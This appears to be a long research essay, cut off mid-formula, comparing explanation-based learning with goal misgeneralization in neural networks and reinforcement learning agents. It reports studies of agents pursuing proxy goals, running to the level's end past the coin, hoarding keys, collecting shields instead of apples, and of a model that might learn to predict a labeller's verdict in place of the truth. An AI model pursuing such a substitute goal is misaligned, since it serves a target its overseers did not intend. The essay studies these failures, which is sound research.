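A program can keep several conjectures when the data don't yet favour one. Rosenbloom and Aasman had Soar learn what makes an object "good"; the correct answer was that it can move. The first two good objects were a large square on wheels and a large ellipse on tracks. The third object, a large stationary rectangle, was not good. IOE would have required a large size, because both good objects were large. After these three examples, Soar had inferred that a good object must be mobile and can have any shape, but it kept both "large" and "any" as possibilities for size. It could reject "large" only after an example of a small good object.

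## Does the same mistake appear in learners without written rules?

The learners described so far all began with written rules. Even KBANN built its neural network from a written theory before training it. But a neural network can also learn with the help of other trained networks, and people bring prior knowledge to each new example. This background knowledge affects what they learn, even though nobody has written it down as rules.

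### A theory made of trained networks

In the early 1990s, Tom Mitchell, who had helped to define EBG, and Sebastian Thrun developed explanation-based neural network learning (EBNN). *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning for Robot Control* applied it to a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting the walls or an obstacle. The robot's domain theory consisted of five neural networks, one for each action. Each network received a description of the robot's situation, such as its distance and angle to the obstacle, and predicted the situation after the action. The networks learned to predict from examples, so the theory was only approximately right.

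The robot then had to learn an evaluation function, which estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring. If the robot reached the goal in three actions, an ordinary learner would record only that those actions, in those situations, led to a reward. EBNN also explains the episode by using the networks to predict each step after the fact, then calculating how the reward would have changed if the earlier situations had been slightly different.

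It can do this because a network's output changes smoothly with its inputs, so the output has a slope with respect to each input. Call the three situations $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, the networks for the three actions $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$, and the reward $R$, which the last network also predicts. By the chain rule, the slopes multiply:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial s_1}\approx\frac{\partial M_3(s_3)}{\partial s_3}\cdot\frac{\partial M_2(s_2)}{\partial s_2}\cdot\frac{\partial M_1(s_1)}{\partial s_1}$$

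If a feature's slope is large, a small change in that feature would change the reward a lot, so the theory implies that the feature matters. If the slope is close to zero, the theory implies that the feature is irrelevant, at least in situations like this one.

*Integrating Inductive Neural Network Learning and Explanation-Based Learning* (Thrun and Mitchell, 1993) contrasts these slopes with the conditions that a symbolic learner extracts from a proof. A proof either uses a feature or doesn't, while a slope measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the feature near the example. The two methods can therefore give different results about which features matter. Suppose a network rates how safe it is to put an object of weight $w$ on an end table that weighs 5, using the formula $1/(1+e^{-2(5-w)})$. The slope with respect to weight is about −0.5 for an object weighing 4.9,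 but about −0.0001 for the box in the original stacking example, which weighs 0.1. EBG learned from that box that weight is crucial, but the slope would suggest that weight hardly matters.

### Fitting slopes as well as values

EBNN fits the new function to the observed values and to the theory's slopes at the same time. Course slides from the University of Minnesota Duluth give the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, for the general case. Here $f(x_i)$ is the observed value for example $i$, $\hat f$ is the new network's output, and $A$ is the theory's prediction:

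$$E=\sum_i\left[\bigl(f(x_i)-\hat f(x_i)\bigr)^2+\mu_i\sum_j\left(\frac{\partial A}{\partial x_j}-\frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial x_j}\right)^2_{x=x_i}\right]$$

$$\mu_i=1-\frac{|A(x_i)-f(x_i)|}{c}$$

The first term penalizes wrong values, and the second penalizes slopes that differ from the theory's. The weight $\mu_i$ discounts the slopes at any example whose value the theory predicts badly, and the constant $c$ keeps this weight between 0 and 1. For the robot, the discount compounds over an episode. If each prediction is 90% accurate, the slopes three steps before the end get a weight of $0.9^3$, or about 0.73.

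EBNN takes slopes from the theory, but the weight it gives them depends on whether the theory's values are right. The values can be right even when the slopes are wrong, as an invented example shows. A network has to learn how far a tabletop sags under a crate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sag equals the crate's weight. The two training crates weigh 0.2 and 0.8. By coincidence, each crate's redness, on the same scale, equals its weight, and the theory wrongly predicts sag from redness.

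| What the new network learns | Loss from values | Loss from slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Sag equals weight (true) | 0 | 4 |
| Sag equals redness (false) | 0 | 0 |

The values fit both rules equally well. The theory predicts both values perfectly, so its slopes get full weight and push the network towards the false rule. A white crate weighing 0.8 would expose the mistake, because the theory would predict no sag. With $c=1$, the weight on that example's slopes would drop to 0.2, but the slopes from the first two crates would keep full weight.

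Similarly, the stacking program's wrong weight for end tables went unnoticed because it didn't change the answer for the training example. Mitchell and Thrun acknowledged that their discount was a heuristic and left open how generally it would work.

### Nine theories for one robot

Mitchell and Thrun trained nine versions of the theory to find out how much its quality matters. The worst was trained on 5 examples for each action, and the best on 8,192. They then measured how often the robot succeeded from new starting positions, averaging over three runs.

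With the discount, robots with more accurate theories did better after the same amount of practice. As the theories got worse, the advantage shrank until EBNN only matched a learner with no theory. Mitchell and Thrun also ran all nine versions without the discount and present the difference as evidence that the discount is important. Without it, slopes from a network trained on 5 examples count as much as slopes from one trained on 8,192.

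This is good evidence that EBNN can cope with theories that are wrong because they have had too little training. Such theories make visibly bad predictions, which the discount detects. The experiment didn't include a theory like the one about red crates, which predicts well in training for the wrong reason. The experiment also used neural networks only for the theory. The evaluation function used a simpler method, which stored past examples and fitted a curve to the three nearest ones, because this worked better on the task.

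### One picture of a shoe

A later experiment shows more directly which features EBNN takes from its theory. In *Learning One More Thing*, Thrun and Mitchell (1994) photographed seven objects 100 times each, varying their position and often the lighting. They used five of the objects to train the domain theory, a network that judges whether two pictures show the same object. A second network then had to distinguish the other two, a shoe and a pair of glasses, after training on one picture of each.

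Over 100 runs, the second network averaged 59.7% accuracy without the theory and 74.8% with it, where guessing would give 50%. In one run, the shoe and the glasses happened to be in different places in the two training pictures, so location predicted the answer perfectly, much as the end of the level had predicted where the coin was for the video-game agent. Without the theory, the network treated location as the crucial feature and got only 52.5% of the test pictures right. With the theory, the network avoided this mistake and got 85.5% right.

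The slopes also showed which features the protected network relied on. On average, they were about twice as large for colour (0.11) as for saturation (0.063) or brightness (0.056). When Thrun and Mitchell removed the colour information, accuracy with the theory fell to 57.9%, but it stayed above 72% when they removed either saturation or brightness instead. Relying on colour was sensible because the objects mostly differed in colour, but the same theory could easily mislead a network that had to distinguish two brown shoes by their shape.

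In this experiment, Thrun and Mitchell got 74.1% when they weighted the slopes by the theory's accuracy, about the same as without the weighting.

A comparison in Thrun's *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?* suggests that the improvement came from something other than the explanations. Thrun gave several methods the same task, and some of them used the five earlier objects without calculating any slopes.

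| Method | Uses the earlier objects? | Calculates slopes? | Accuracy with one picture of each object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | No | No | 59.7% |
| One network trained on all the objects together | Yes | No | 62.1% |
| Comparison using a learned description of the pictures | Yes | No | 74.4% |
| Comparison using a learned measure of similarity | Yes | No | 75.2% |
| EBNN | Yes | Yes | 74.8% |

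The differences among the last three methods are not statistically significant. The learned similarity measure is the same kind of network that serves as EBNN's theory, applied directly to new pictures. With so little data, the knowledge in that network seems to have produced the improvement, and turning it into an explanation added no measurable benefit. After 20 training examples, EBNN was ahead of the learned similarity measure, 90.8% to 87.3%, but an ordinary network had reached 88.4%.

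### Vehicles for hot and cold places

Thrun observes that people, too, often generalize correctly from a single example, citing work by the psychologists Ahn and Brewer. But people can draw on so much knowledge that a correct generalization doesn't show whether they reached it by explaining the example. A better test is to give two groups the same examples and ask only one group to explain them.

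In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) asked 240 people, mostly students, to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories, "Dax" and "Kez". Each description gave the vehicle's unique colour, one feature related to climate, and three irrelevant features, such as the number of doors. A Dax might drive on glaciers or have heavy insulation, while a Kez might drive in jungles. People could therefore memorize ten colours or notice that Daxes were for cold places and Kezes for warm ones.

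No description mentioned "cold places", and each climate feature was different, so participants could see the pattern only if they already knew what glaciers and insulation have in common. This knowledge was true, but for half of the participants the pattern it revealed was misleading, because two of the ten vehicles broke it. The exceptions changed from round to round, so only the colours were completely reliable.

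After each guess, the participants saw the right answer and had seven seconds to study it. The researchers asked one group to explain aloud why the vehicle might belong to its category, and the other group to say whatever they were thinking. Both groups talked, so talking couldn't account for a difference between them. Participants repeated the ten vehicles until they got all of them right or had completed 15 rounds. When the pattern was misleading, 52% of the explainers never got a perfect round, compared with 25% of those thinking aloud.

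A second experiment, with 164 participants, described ten people who gave to charity either rarely or frequently. Each person had a name and photograph, and their age and personality each predicted how often they gave, either without exception or with two exceptions. This time, the comparison group expected to explain the people's behaviour later but didn't have to explain it while studying. The table gives effects as Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two groups in standard deviations.

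| Experiment | Effect of explaining when the patterns always held | Effect of explaining when they had exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Slightly faster learning, possibly by chance ($d=0.26$) | Slower learning ($d=0.38$) |
| Donors | No clear effect on errors ($d=0.08$) | More errors ($d=0.54$) |

These effects are small to moderate, and many explainers still learned the categories. But feedback was slow to correct the mistake. In the second experiment, explainers made more errors than the comparison group on the exceptions by the second round, and still did in the fifth and final round. They didn't make significantly more errors on the people who fitted the patterns. However, the difference between explaining's effect on exceptions and its effect on the rest was just short of statistical significance ($p=0.054$), so the evidence that explaining raised errors overall is stronger than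 the evidence that it raised them more on exceptions.

### Does explaining choose the features?

The first experiment also tested what people had learned by showing them one feature at a time. Explainers were better than the other group at classifying the climate features but worse at classifying the colours. Explaining therefore doesn't simply make people pay more attention, since that should have improved both.

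Participants then classified vehicles that combined a colour from one category with a climate feature from the other. For those who had seen no exceptions, "go by colour" and "go by climate" had given the same answers throughout training but gave different answers for these new vehicles. The explainers chose climate more often. Neither choice was an error, because the training examples fit both rules. The request to explain acted as an inductive bias, changing how people generalized from identical data.

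Thrun's comparison of methods suggested that the benefit came from background knowledge and that explaining added little. Here, the two groups did not obviously differ in what they knew about glaciers, yet explaining changed which features they learned. One reason may be that people and EBNN explain differently. EBNN calculates slopes from a fixed theory. Williams and Lombrozo argue in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* that explaining leads people to interpret what they are learning in terms of unifying patterns. On this account, the preference for broad patterns comes from the act of explaining, regardless of what the person knows.

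Williams and Lombrozo (2013) found that explaining can be a way of using prior knowledge to judge how far an observed pattern extends. Williams and colleagues also expected that asking people to explain would have little effect if they knew too little to think of a plausible pattern, or if they would have found the pattern anyway.

Participants in these experiments overgeneralized because they expected the categories to follow a pattern that held only most of the time. Their beliefs about climate were true, whereas overgeneralization in EBL usually comes from a flawed theory. They also had direct evidence against the pattern in every round, which an EBG program would never have checked. The closest parallel in EBL is a learner that treats a default as a strict rule.

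Williams and colleagues didn't test what happens when people explain from false beliefs. The donor experiment comes closest, since many people have opinions about whether the young or the outgoing are generous. Some participants saw a version in which younger, outgoing people gave often, and others saw one in which they gave rarely. The version made no difference, so any such opinions participants held don't seem to explain the result.

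Williams and colleagues describe an earlier study of causal reasoning that found something closer to an EBL program's neglect of data. Students who had explained causal claims were more likely afterwards to justify such claims by describing a possible mechanism and to ignore relevant evidence about whether the cause and effect occurred together.

Williams and colleagues designed their tasks to make explaining harmful, so the results don't show how often it does harm elsewhere. They point out that in noisy data, ignoring exceptions can help a learner find a real pattern. A computer error also destroyed nearly all the recordings of what people said, so the experiments can't show whether the people who misclassified the exceptions were the ones who had talked about the pattern.

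## What would play the part of the domain theory in a trained network?

EBNN kept its background knowledge in separate networks that the designers had trained for that purpose. Most trained networks have no such part, so if EBL is to help explain goal misgeneralization, something else has to serve as the domain theory. The obvious candidate is whatever the network learned earlier.

The following argument is a conjecture, and any of its steps could be false. The training examples fit several goals. What the network has already learned favours one feature of those examples as the reason an action earned its reward, and training strengthens behaviour that depends on that feature. If the earlier learning was false or incomplete, the network acquires the wrong goal, much as an EBL program with a flawed theory acquires the wrong rule.

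| Part of EBL | Closest counterpart in a network | In the video game with the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Goal concept | Reward or labels | Reward for reaching the coin |
| Domain theory | Background knowledge or built-in bias | Built-in bias only |
| Operational features | Features the network represents | Whatever the agent can detect on the screen |
| Learned rule | What the policy acts on | Roughly, "move right" |

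The video-game agent had no pretraining, so only its built-in bias could stand in for a domain theory. In *Declarative Bias*, Russell and Grosof (1990) showed that committing to a particular set of hypotheses is equivalent to assuming a certain logical sentence. For instance, a program that considers only definitions about weight in effect assumes that nothing but weight affects safety. But every learner has some such bias, so if bias counted as a domain theory, the comparison with explanation-based learning could never fail.

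A domain theory could be defined more narrowly, as background knowledge that the network learned from other data and that could be true or false of the subject. By that definition, the video-game agent had no domain theory, and EBL does little to explain why it ran to the end of the level. A language model is a much better candidate because it has learned a great deal from its pretraining text.

The closest published idea is probably the account of language models that Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give in *The Persona Selection Model*. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many kinds of character, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer, since training should make the assistant more like that character. Like EBL, this uses prior knowledge to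 interpret an example, but it weighs evidence between characters and involves no proof. Marks and his colleagues don't mention EBL or claim that the general idea is original.

### Where the parts don't match

An EBL program receives a definition of its goal concept before it processes any examples. In an example from DeJong and Mooney, the definition of a cup is an open vessel that is stable and liftable. The program can be wrong about which objects are liftable, but not about whether a cup must be liftable.

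A network usually gets only rewards or labels for particular cases. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers an agent trained to predict whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the agent could learn to predict either correctness or the label the human engineer would give. It could learn to predict the engineer's label even if it is excellent at recognizing correct code. The stacking program with a false rule about end tables has the right goal concept but misjudges which stacks satisfy it, which is nearly the opposite mistake.

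Some EBL programs came closer to choosing a wrong goal. Flann and Dietterich discuss OCCAM, whose theory defined coercion as achieving a goal by making a threat. In one example, a country threatened to stop selling an essential product to another. This was also an economic sanction, a narrower concept that OCCAM had to learn. OCCAM worked out when such a threat would succeed and took those conditions as the definition of a sanction. Because the theory lacked some features, the resulting concept left out the fact that the threatened country would pay more for the product elsewhere. Pazzani had to add those features to the theory before the definition included this fact.

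Another mismatch is that EBG ignores contrary examples, while gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce its error on the examples, including any that break the rule it has been following. This should make a network easier to correct than an EBG program. It also makes a network easier to mislead, because relying on a feature that merely accompanies success can reduce the error too.

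The most serious mismatch is that a network may never form anything like an explanation. The explanation wouldn't have to be a proof, since Rosenbloom and Aasman required only that a domain theory provide some way to generate a structure of dependencies between the example and the goal concept. *Explanation Based Learning as Constrained Search* replaces proof with plausible reasoning and uses several explanations to narrow the possible generalizations. But the network would at least have to extrapolate from what it knows, and accurate predictions don't guarantee that it does.

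In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned trained networks on many small data sets consistent with a theory, and checked whether the networks extended each one as the theory would. One network had learned to predict the orbits of planets almost perfectly, but it did badly when they fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces. They then looked for formulas that matched its predictions in five different samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's.

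They also tested networks that had learned to make legal moves in the board game Othello. The networks tended to treat different positions alike if the same moves were legal in both. That is enough to predict the next move, but not to answer other questions about the board.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with orbits to the design of the network. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues gave their network continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep its errors from building up. The network fitted an ellipse, as Kepler had, when it could use a long stretch of the planet's past, but developed an internal representation of Newtonian forces when it could use only the most recent positions.

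The data in this experiment were simpler, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun. Still, the result suggests that a network can acquire something like a theory, and that an engineer's choice about how much of the past the network can use may determine which theory it acquires.

### Perhaps easy features simply win

A rival account explains goal misgeneralization without background beliefs. It attributes the learner's choice of feature to salience, which is how readily the learner picks up a feature, regardless of how well that feature predicts success. Simple features tend to be salient for neural networks, a tendency called simplicity bias.

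*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the standard demonstration, an experiment that Harshay Shah and colleagues published in 2020. Each training image had two halves. One class paired a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other paired a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but every network the team trained relied entirely on the digit, so replacing the photograph did not change the network's answer.

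The 2026 work, however, examined the strongest components of what networks learn and found that the networks generally do pick up the photographs. A network can therefore learn about a feature without using it to decide.

A network can rely on simple features even when they predict less well than others. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks may learn from a few broad, smooth patterns in images although many finer details would predict better. Once the network starts to use the simple patterns, they dominate its training, and little signal is left for learning the finer details.

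*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes simplicity bias as a tendency to prefer simple functions even before training, so this preference can't all come from background knowledge.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turned the idea into a prediction about when a network will switch features. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. A rule $p$ costs $L(p)$ bits to describe, plus $D(p)$ extra bits for each of the $N$ examples because its predictions are imperfect:

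$$\text{cost}(p)=L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$$

A harder rule that predicts better becomes the cheaper choice once the number of examples passes

$$N^{*}=\frac{L(\text{hard})-L(\text{easy})}{D(\text{easy})-D(\text{hard})}$$

Suppose a rule about colour takes 100 bits to describe and gives the right label 89% of the time, so correcting its errors takes about 0.5 bits per example. A rule about shape takes 600 bits to describe and is always right. The shape rule is 500 bits longer, so the learner should switch to it after about 500/0.5 = 1,000 examples.

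If colour also gives the right label every time, the denominator is zero and no amount of data will cause a switch, as in the video game with the coin. If 1% of the examples break the colour rule, the waste is about 0.08 bits per example, and the switch should come after roughly 6,200 examples, about 62 of them exceptions.

Marty and colleagues tested their theory on networks that had to judge whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. The digit's colour and a small pattern at the edge of the image each partly predicted the answer. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed points at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually. More data didn't always help. When the edge patterns predicted the answer better than the digit's shape but took longer to learn, networks used the shape at first and switched to the patterns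 once they had enough examples.

### When knowledge makes a feature simple

The two accounts are harder to separate than they look, because a rule's simplicity depends on the learner. Marty and colleagues measure a rule's complexity by how quickly a particular learner acquires it, and they note that prior knowledge affects this measure. Pretraining could reduce the complexity of the shape rule from 600 bits to 200, and the switch would then come after 200 examples. If pretraining reduced it to 50 bits, the network would learn the shape rule over the colour rule even if the two always gave the same answer.

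There is some evidence for such a combination in language models. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites an earlier finding by Lovering and colleagues that a feature's influence on a model's decisions is predicted by how easily the model can extract the feature after pretraining and by how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide.

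Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* applies a similar idea to values. It speculates that some values may be easier for a model to learn because they are common in its pretraining text, so training only has to create a pointer to something the model already represents clearly and in detail.

So salience can come from background knowledge. The remaining dispute is whether the content of that knowledge matters. Suppose a network was trained on a lot of text about red labels, which may make redness easy to use. If the EBL comparison is right, it should also matter whether that text described red labels as marking light boxes or as only decoration.

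### Four tests

An experimenter can try to tell the accounts apart by changing one thing at a time and then testing the network in a situation where goals that called for the same actions throughout training call for different ones.

| What the experimenter changes | Prediction if the content of background knowledge matters | Prediction if only salience matters |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier claims about which feature matters, with equal exposure to each feature | The learned goal changes | The learned goal stays the same |
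| The number of contrary examples | The number needed depends on what the earlier claims implied | The number needed depends on how hard the right feature is to use |
| How conspicuous a feature is | No change, if the network can still detect it | The learned goal shifts towards the conspicuous feature |
| The reason supplied with each example | The goal follows the reason, even one that rules a feature out | The goal follows whichever feature the reason mentions |

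**The same examples after different background.** *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) came close to this test. It compared versions of the language model RoBERTa pretrained on different amounts of text. Each version then learned to classify sentences from examples where a grammatical feature and a superficial one gave the same answer. The models represented both kinds of feature after relatively little pretraining, but began to prefer grammatical ones only after more than a billion words.

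This shows that earlier training can change what a network learns from identical examples. It doesn't show that a belief made the difference, since more text could simply have made grammar easier to use. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), early training on formal languages (artificial languages with exact rules) also gave models linguistic biases, even though such languages contain no claims about the world. A better test would train two copies of a model on separate sets of documents that mention the same features equally often but make opposite claims about which one matters.

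If a network behaved exactly like EBG, a few contrary examples would have no effect, so any correction counts against the most literal version of the comparison. To separate the other accounts, the experimenter has to compare how many contrary examples are needed to correct the same mistake after different background documents. The experimenter also has to check that the network has the wrong goal and hasn't just become incompetent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) did this by scoring agents on a proxy goal that it never used in training.

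**A more conspicuous feature.** *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) used artificial data to vary how available, or conspicuous, a feature was separately from how well it predicted the answer, and found that networks can favor a more available feature over a more predictive one. Experiments have to separate the two deliberately because they can rise together. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the right answer.

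Pretrained models raise a further difficulty because they could have learned from their data that people who design games and forms tend to make the important parts stand out. Agents without pretraining avoid this problem, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* found that some features influence such agents' goals more strongly than others.

Explanations supplied with the training examples could play this part. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021), agents had to choose the odd one out among several objects. During training, the right object was unusual in colour, shape and texture at once. Some agents received explanations that mentioned only one of these features. When the three features later pointed to different objects, these agents chose by the feature their explanations had mentioned more than 85%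 of the time, although the reward had never favoured it over the other two. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found the same pattern in agents that learned by observing an expert.

The explanation may have produced this result by supplying a reason, or only by drawing attention to a feature by naming it. Giving agents explanations such as "this is the right object, and its colour has nothing to do with it" would separate the two possibilities. Agents should then choose by colour more often if naming the feature matters, and less often if the reason does.

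## What decides which goal a reinforcement learning agent acquires?

An agent that learns from scratch starts as a neural network with random weights, so its only initial biases come from its design and training method. If salience can cause goal misgeneralization without background knowledge, it should do so in these agents.

### Coins, cheese and keys

In the coin game, the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach the coin, its only source of reward. After Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent still touched it fairly often because the coin sometimes lay in its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the game, reports that a trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small gap may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Anyone who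 looked only at the success rate could easily think the agent had more or less learned the right goal.

This behaviour fits the goal "move right", but it also fits "reach the wall at the end of the level". To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, and it kept going all 114 times it got there. But the network has a second part, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards.

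In another game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the trained agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner. Until that region was quite large, the agents still relied on location, even though it predicted the reward imperfectly and the cheese predicted it perfectly. This would be expected if location was more salient to the agents than the cheese.

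A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory, in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a substitute goal when it uses simpler features than the intended one or when, as with the keys, the agent achieves it more often.

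An agent may learn the wrong goal even if its training includes the information it needs to learn the right one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al.) describes an agent that gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, which destroy one monster each. In training, each game lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields instead of apples. It had never earned points for shields, only for apples, but preferring shields had barely lowered its score in the short games. Agents trained on 100-step games had some practice without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step games.

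### Is colour easier to learn than shape?

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. One possible explanation is that colour is more salient than shape, since colour is directly present in the pixels while the network has to work out shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to check this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They found the original comparison was unfair because shrinking the image for the agent made the line disappear about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. The first agent they trained after correcting this still preferred the gem.

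Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. Most of these agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still chose the gem.

The likely reason is that the agent receives each image as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either. Against a black background, an agent that uses only the green grid can't detect a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and seems to favour colour over shape. It can detect both a green line and a yellow gem, and given that choice it may well go to the line. Agents on black backgrounds split about evenly between preferring red lines and preferring green ones,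 although many had no strong preference. Their preference between red and green lines accounted for a little over half of the variation in how strongly they preferred the gem to the red line ($R^2=0.56$).

Part of the apparent preference for colour came from an arbitrary choice between two colour grids, which could change when the researchers retrained with a new seed. Only one of 512 agents trained to reach a white line was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A theory of salience can therefore predict at most how often agents will acquire each goal, and one agent's behaviour is weak evidence for any such theory.

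### Preferences among coloured shapes

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by Brown and Young (2026), looks for patterns across 298 agents trained in small mazes. Each goal was to reach an object of a particular colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring). Some agents had one goal throughout. Others trained on one goal for three million steps and then on a second for another three million. Many also trained with a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

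For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They placed each agent in 100 mazes with each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

Training had given the agents no reason to rank these objects consistently. To find out whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object $A$ a score $v_A$ for each agent, and assumed that the difference between two scores determines how often the agent chooses one object over the other:

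$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_A-v_B)}}$$

Such scores can't describe an agent that usually chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly orderly, which makes it more reasonable to say that the agents had goals.

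On average, shape influenced these preferences more than colour did. For example, an agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But some shapes had much more influence than others, and an agent trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red objects to diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

Langosco and colleagues' agents had seemed to prefer colour to shape in a similar maze. Brown and Young used different networks and drew their objects differently, and either difference could matter. Earlier research had also found that convolutional networks, the kind Brown and Young used, tend to classify images by shape. Researchers therefore have to measure salience separately for each kind of agent. If they infer salience only from the goal an agent acquires, they can't use it to explain why the agent acquired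 that goal.

### How a first goal affects the second

Brown and Young's agents that trained in two stages generally kept preferences from their first goal after acquiring a second. For example, an agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses came to value crosses, but it also kept a strong preference for blue objects and for diamonds.

The first goal could also prevent the agent from learning the second one properly. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Red already led it to the new goal, so it had little need to learn about the shape. Soar similarly forms no new rule when an old one already supplies an answer. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

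Brown and Young explain these effects with a model they call latent policy gradients. It represents an agent by ten hidden numbers, rather than the 4.8 million in its network, and simulates how training would change those ten. Each object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on a goal raises that goal's value to a target, and the more salient feature gets more of the increase.

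In a simplified version, let $u_i$ and $u_j$ be the current values of the goal's two features, $k_i$ and $k_j$ their saliences, and $v^*$ the target. The value of feature $i$ then changes by:

$$\Delta u_i=\frac{k_i}{k_i+k_j}\,\bigl(v^*-u_i-u_j\bigr)$$

The fitted model gives red a salience of about 4.5, diamonds 3.5 and crosses 8.9. If all values start at zero and the target is 1, the results are:

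| Training | Value of red | Value of diamonds | Value of crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.34 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Red diamond only | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

In the last row, the agent starts its second stage with red worth 0.56, so it is only 0.44 short of the target. Crosses gain two thirds of that, or 0.29, but would have reached 0.66 if the agent had trained on red crosses alone. The value of diamonds doesn't change because the second goal isn't a diamond.

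The full model also lets training on one feature raise or lower the value of another. It has 57 parameters, which all 298 agents share. Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one goal, then used it to predict the preferences of agents with two. They compared its error with that of simpler versions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones.

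| Model | Average error on agents with two goals |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.185 |
| Same model, ignoring the order of the goals | 0.202 |
| Same model, using only the last goal | 0.264 |
| Every outcome equally likely | 0.378 |

Leaving out the first goal made the predictions much worse, while ignoring the order of the goals hurt them less. So an agent's whole training history matters, but the order accounts for only a small part of the variation.

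These results mostly support the salience account, and more strongly than the earlier experiments did, because the saliences came from one group of agents and predicted the behaviour of another. But an agent's earlier rewards, as well as salience, determine which feature gets the credit for later rewards, which is a little like using background knowledge to interpret an example. The model produces this effect without explanations. It closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, which predicts that an animal will learn little about a new signal that appears together with one that already predicts the food.

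In the model's equations, a feature gains value when it belongs to the goal but tends to lose value when it belongs to a distractor, so the effect of seeing red objects depends on whether they earned rewards. A version fitted only to agents without distractors predicted the preferences of agents with distractors well, with an error of 0.154. Exposure to a feature is therefore probably not enough to explain these preferences. Still, the agents differed in their experience of reward, and nobody had told them anything about red that could be true or false.

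Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. Given how much the seed affected Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents, Brown and Young's averages over many agents are more reliable than their individual cases. They also tested only one kind of network and one training method, in simple mazes.

### Choosing the levels that expose a wrong goal

If an agent's biases favour the wrong goal, its designers can try to include training situations that distinguish that goal from the intended one. A few may be enough. In the coin game, goal misgeneralization became much less common when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels.

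The difficulty is knowing which situations to include. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), proposes a way to find them without knowing the wrong goal in advance. It relies on regret, the difference between the reward an agent gets in a level and the most it could have got. For a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$, where $V$ is the expected reward,

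$$\text{regret}(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)-V(\pi,\theta)$$

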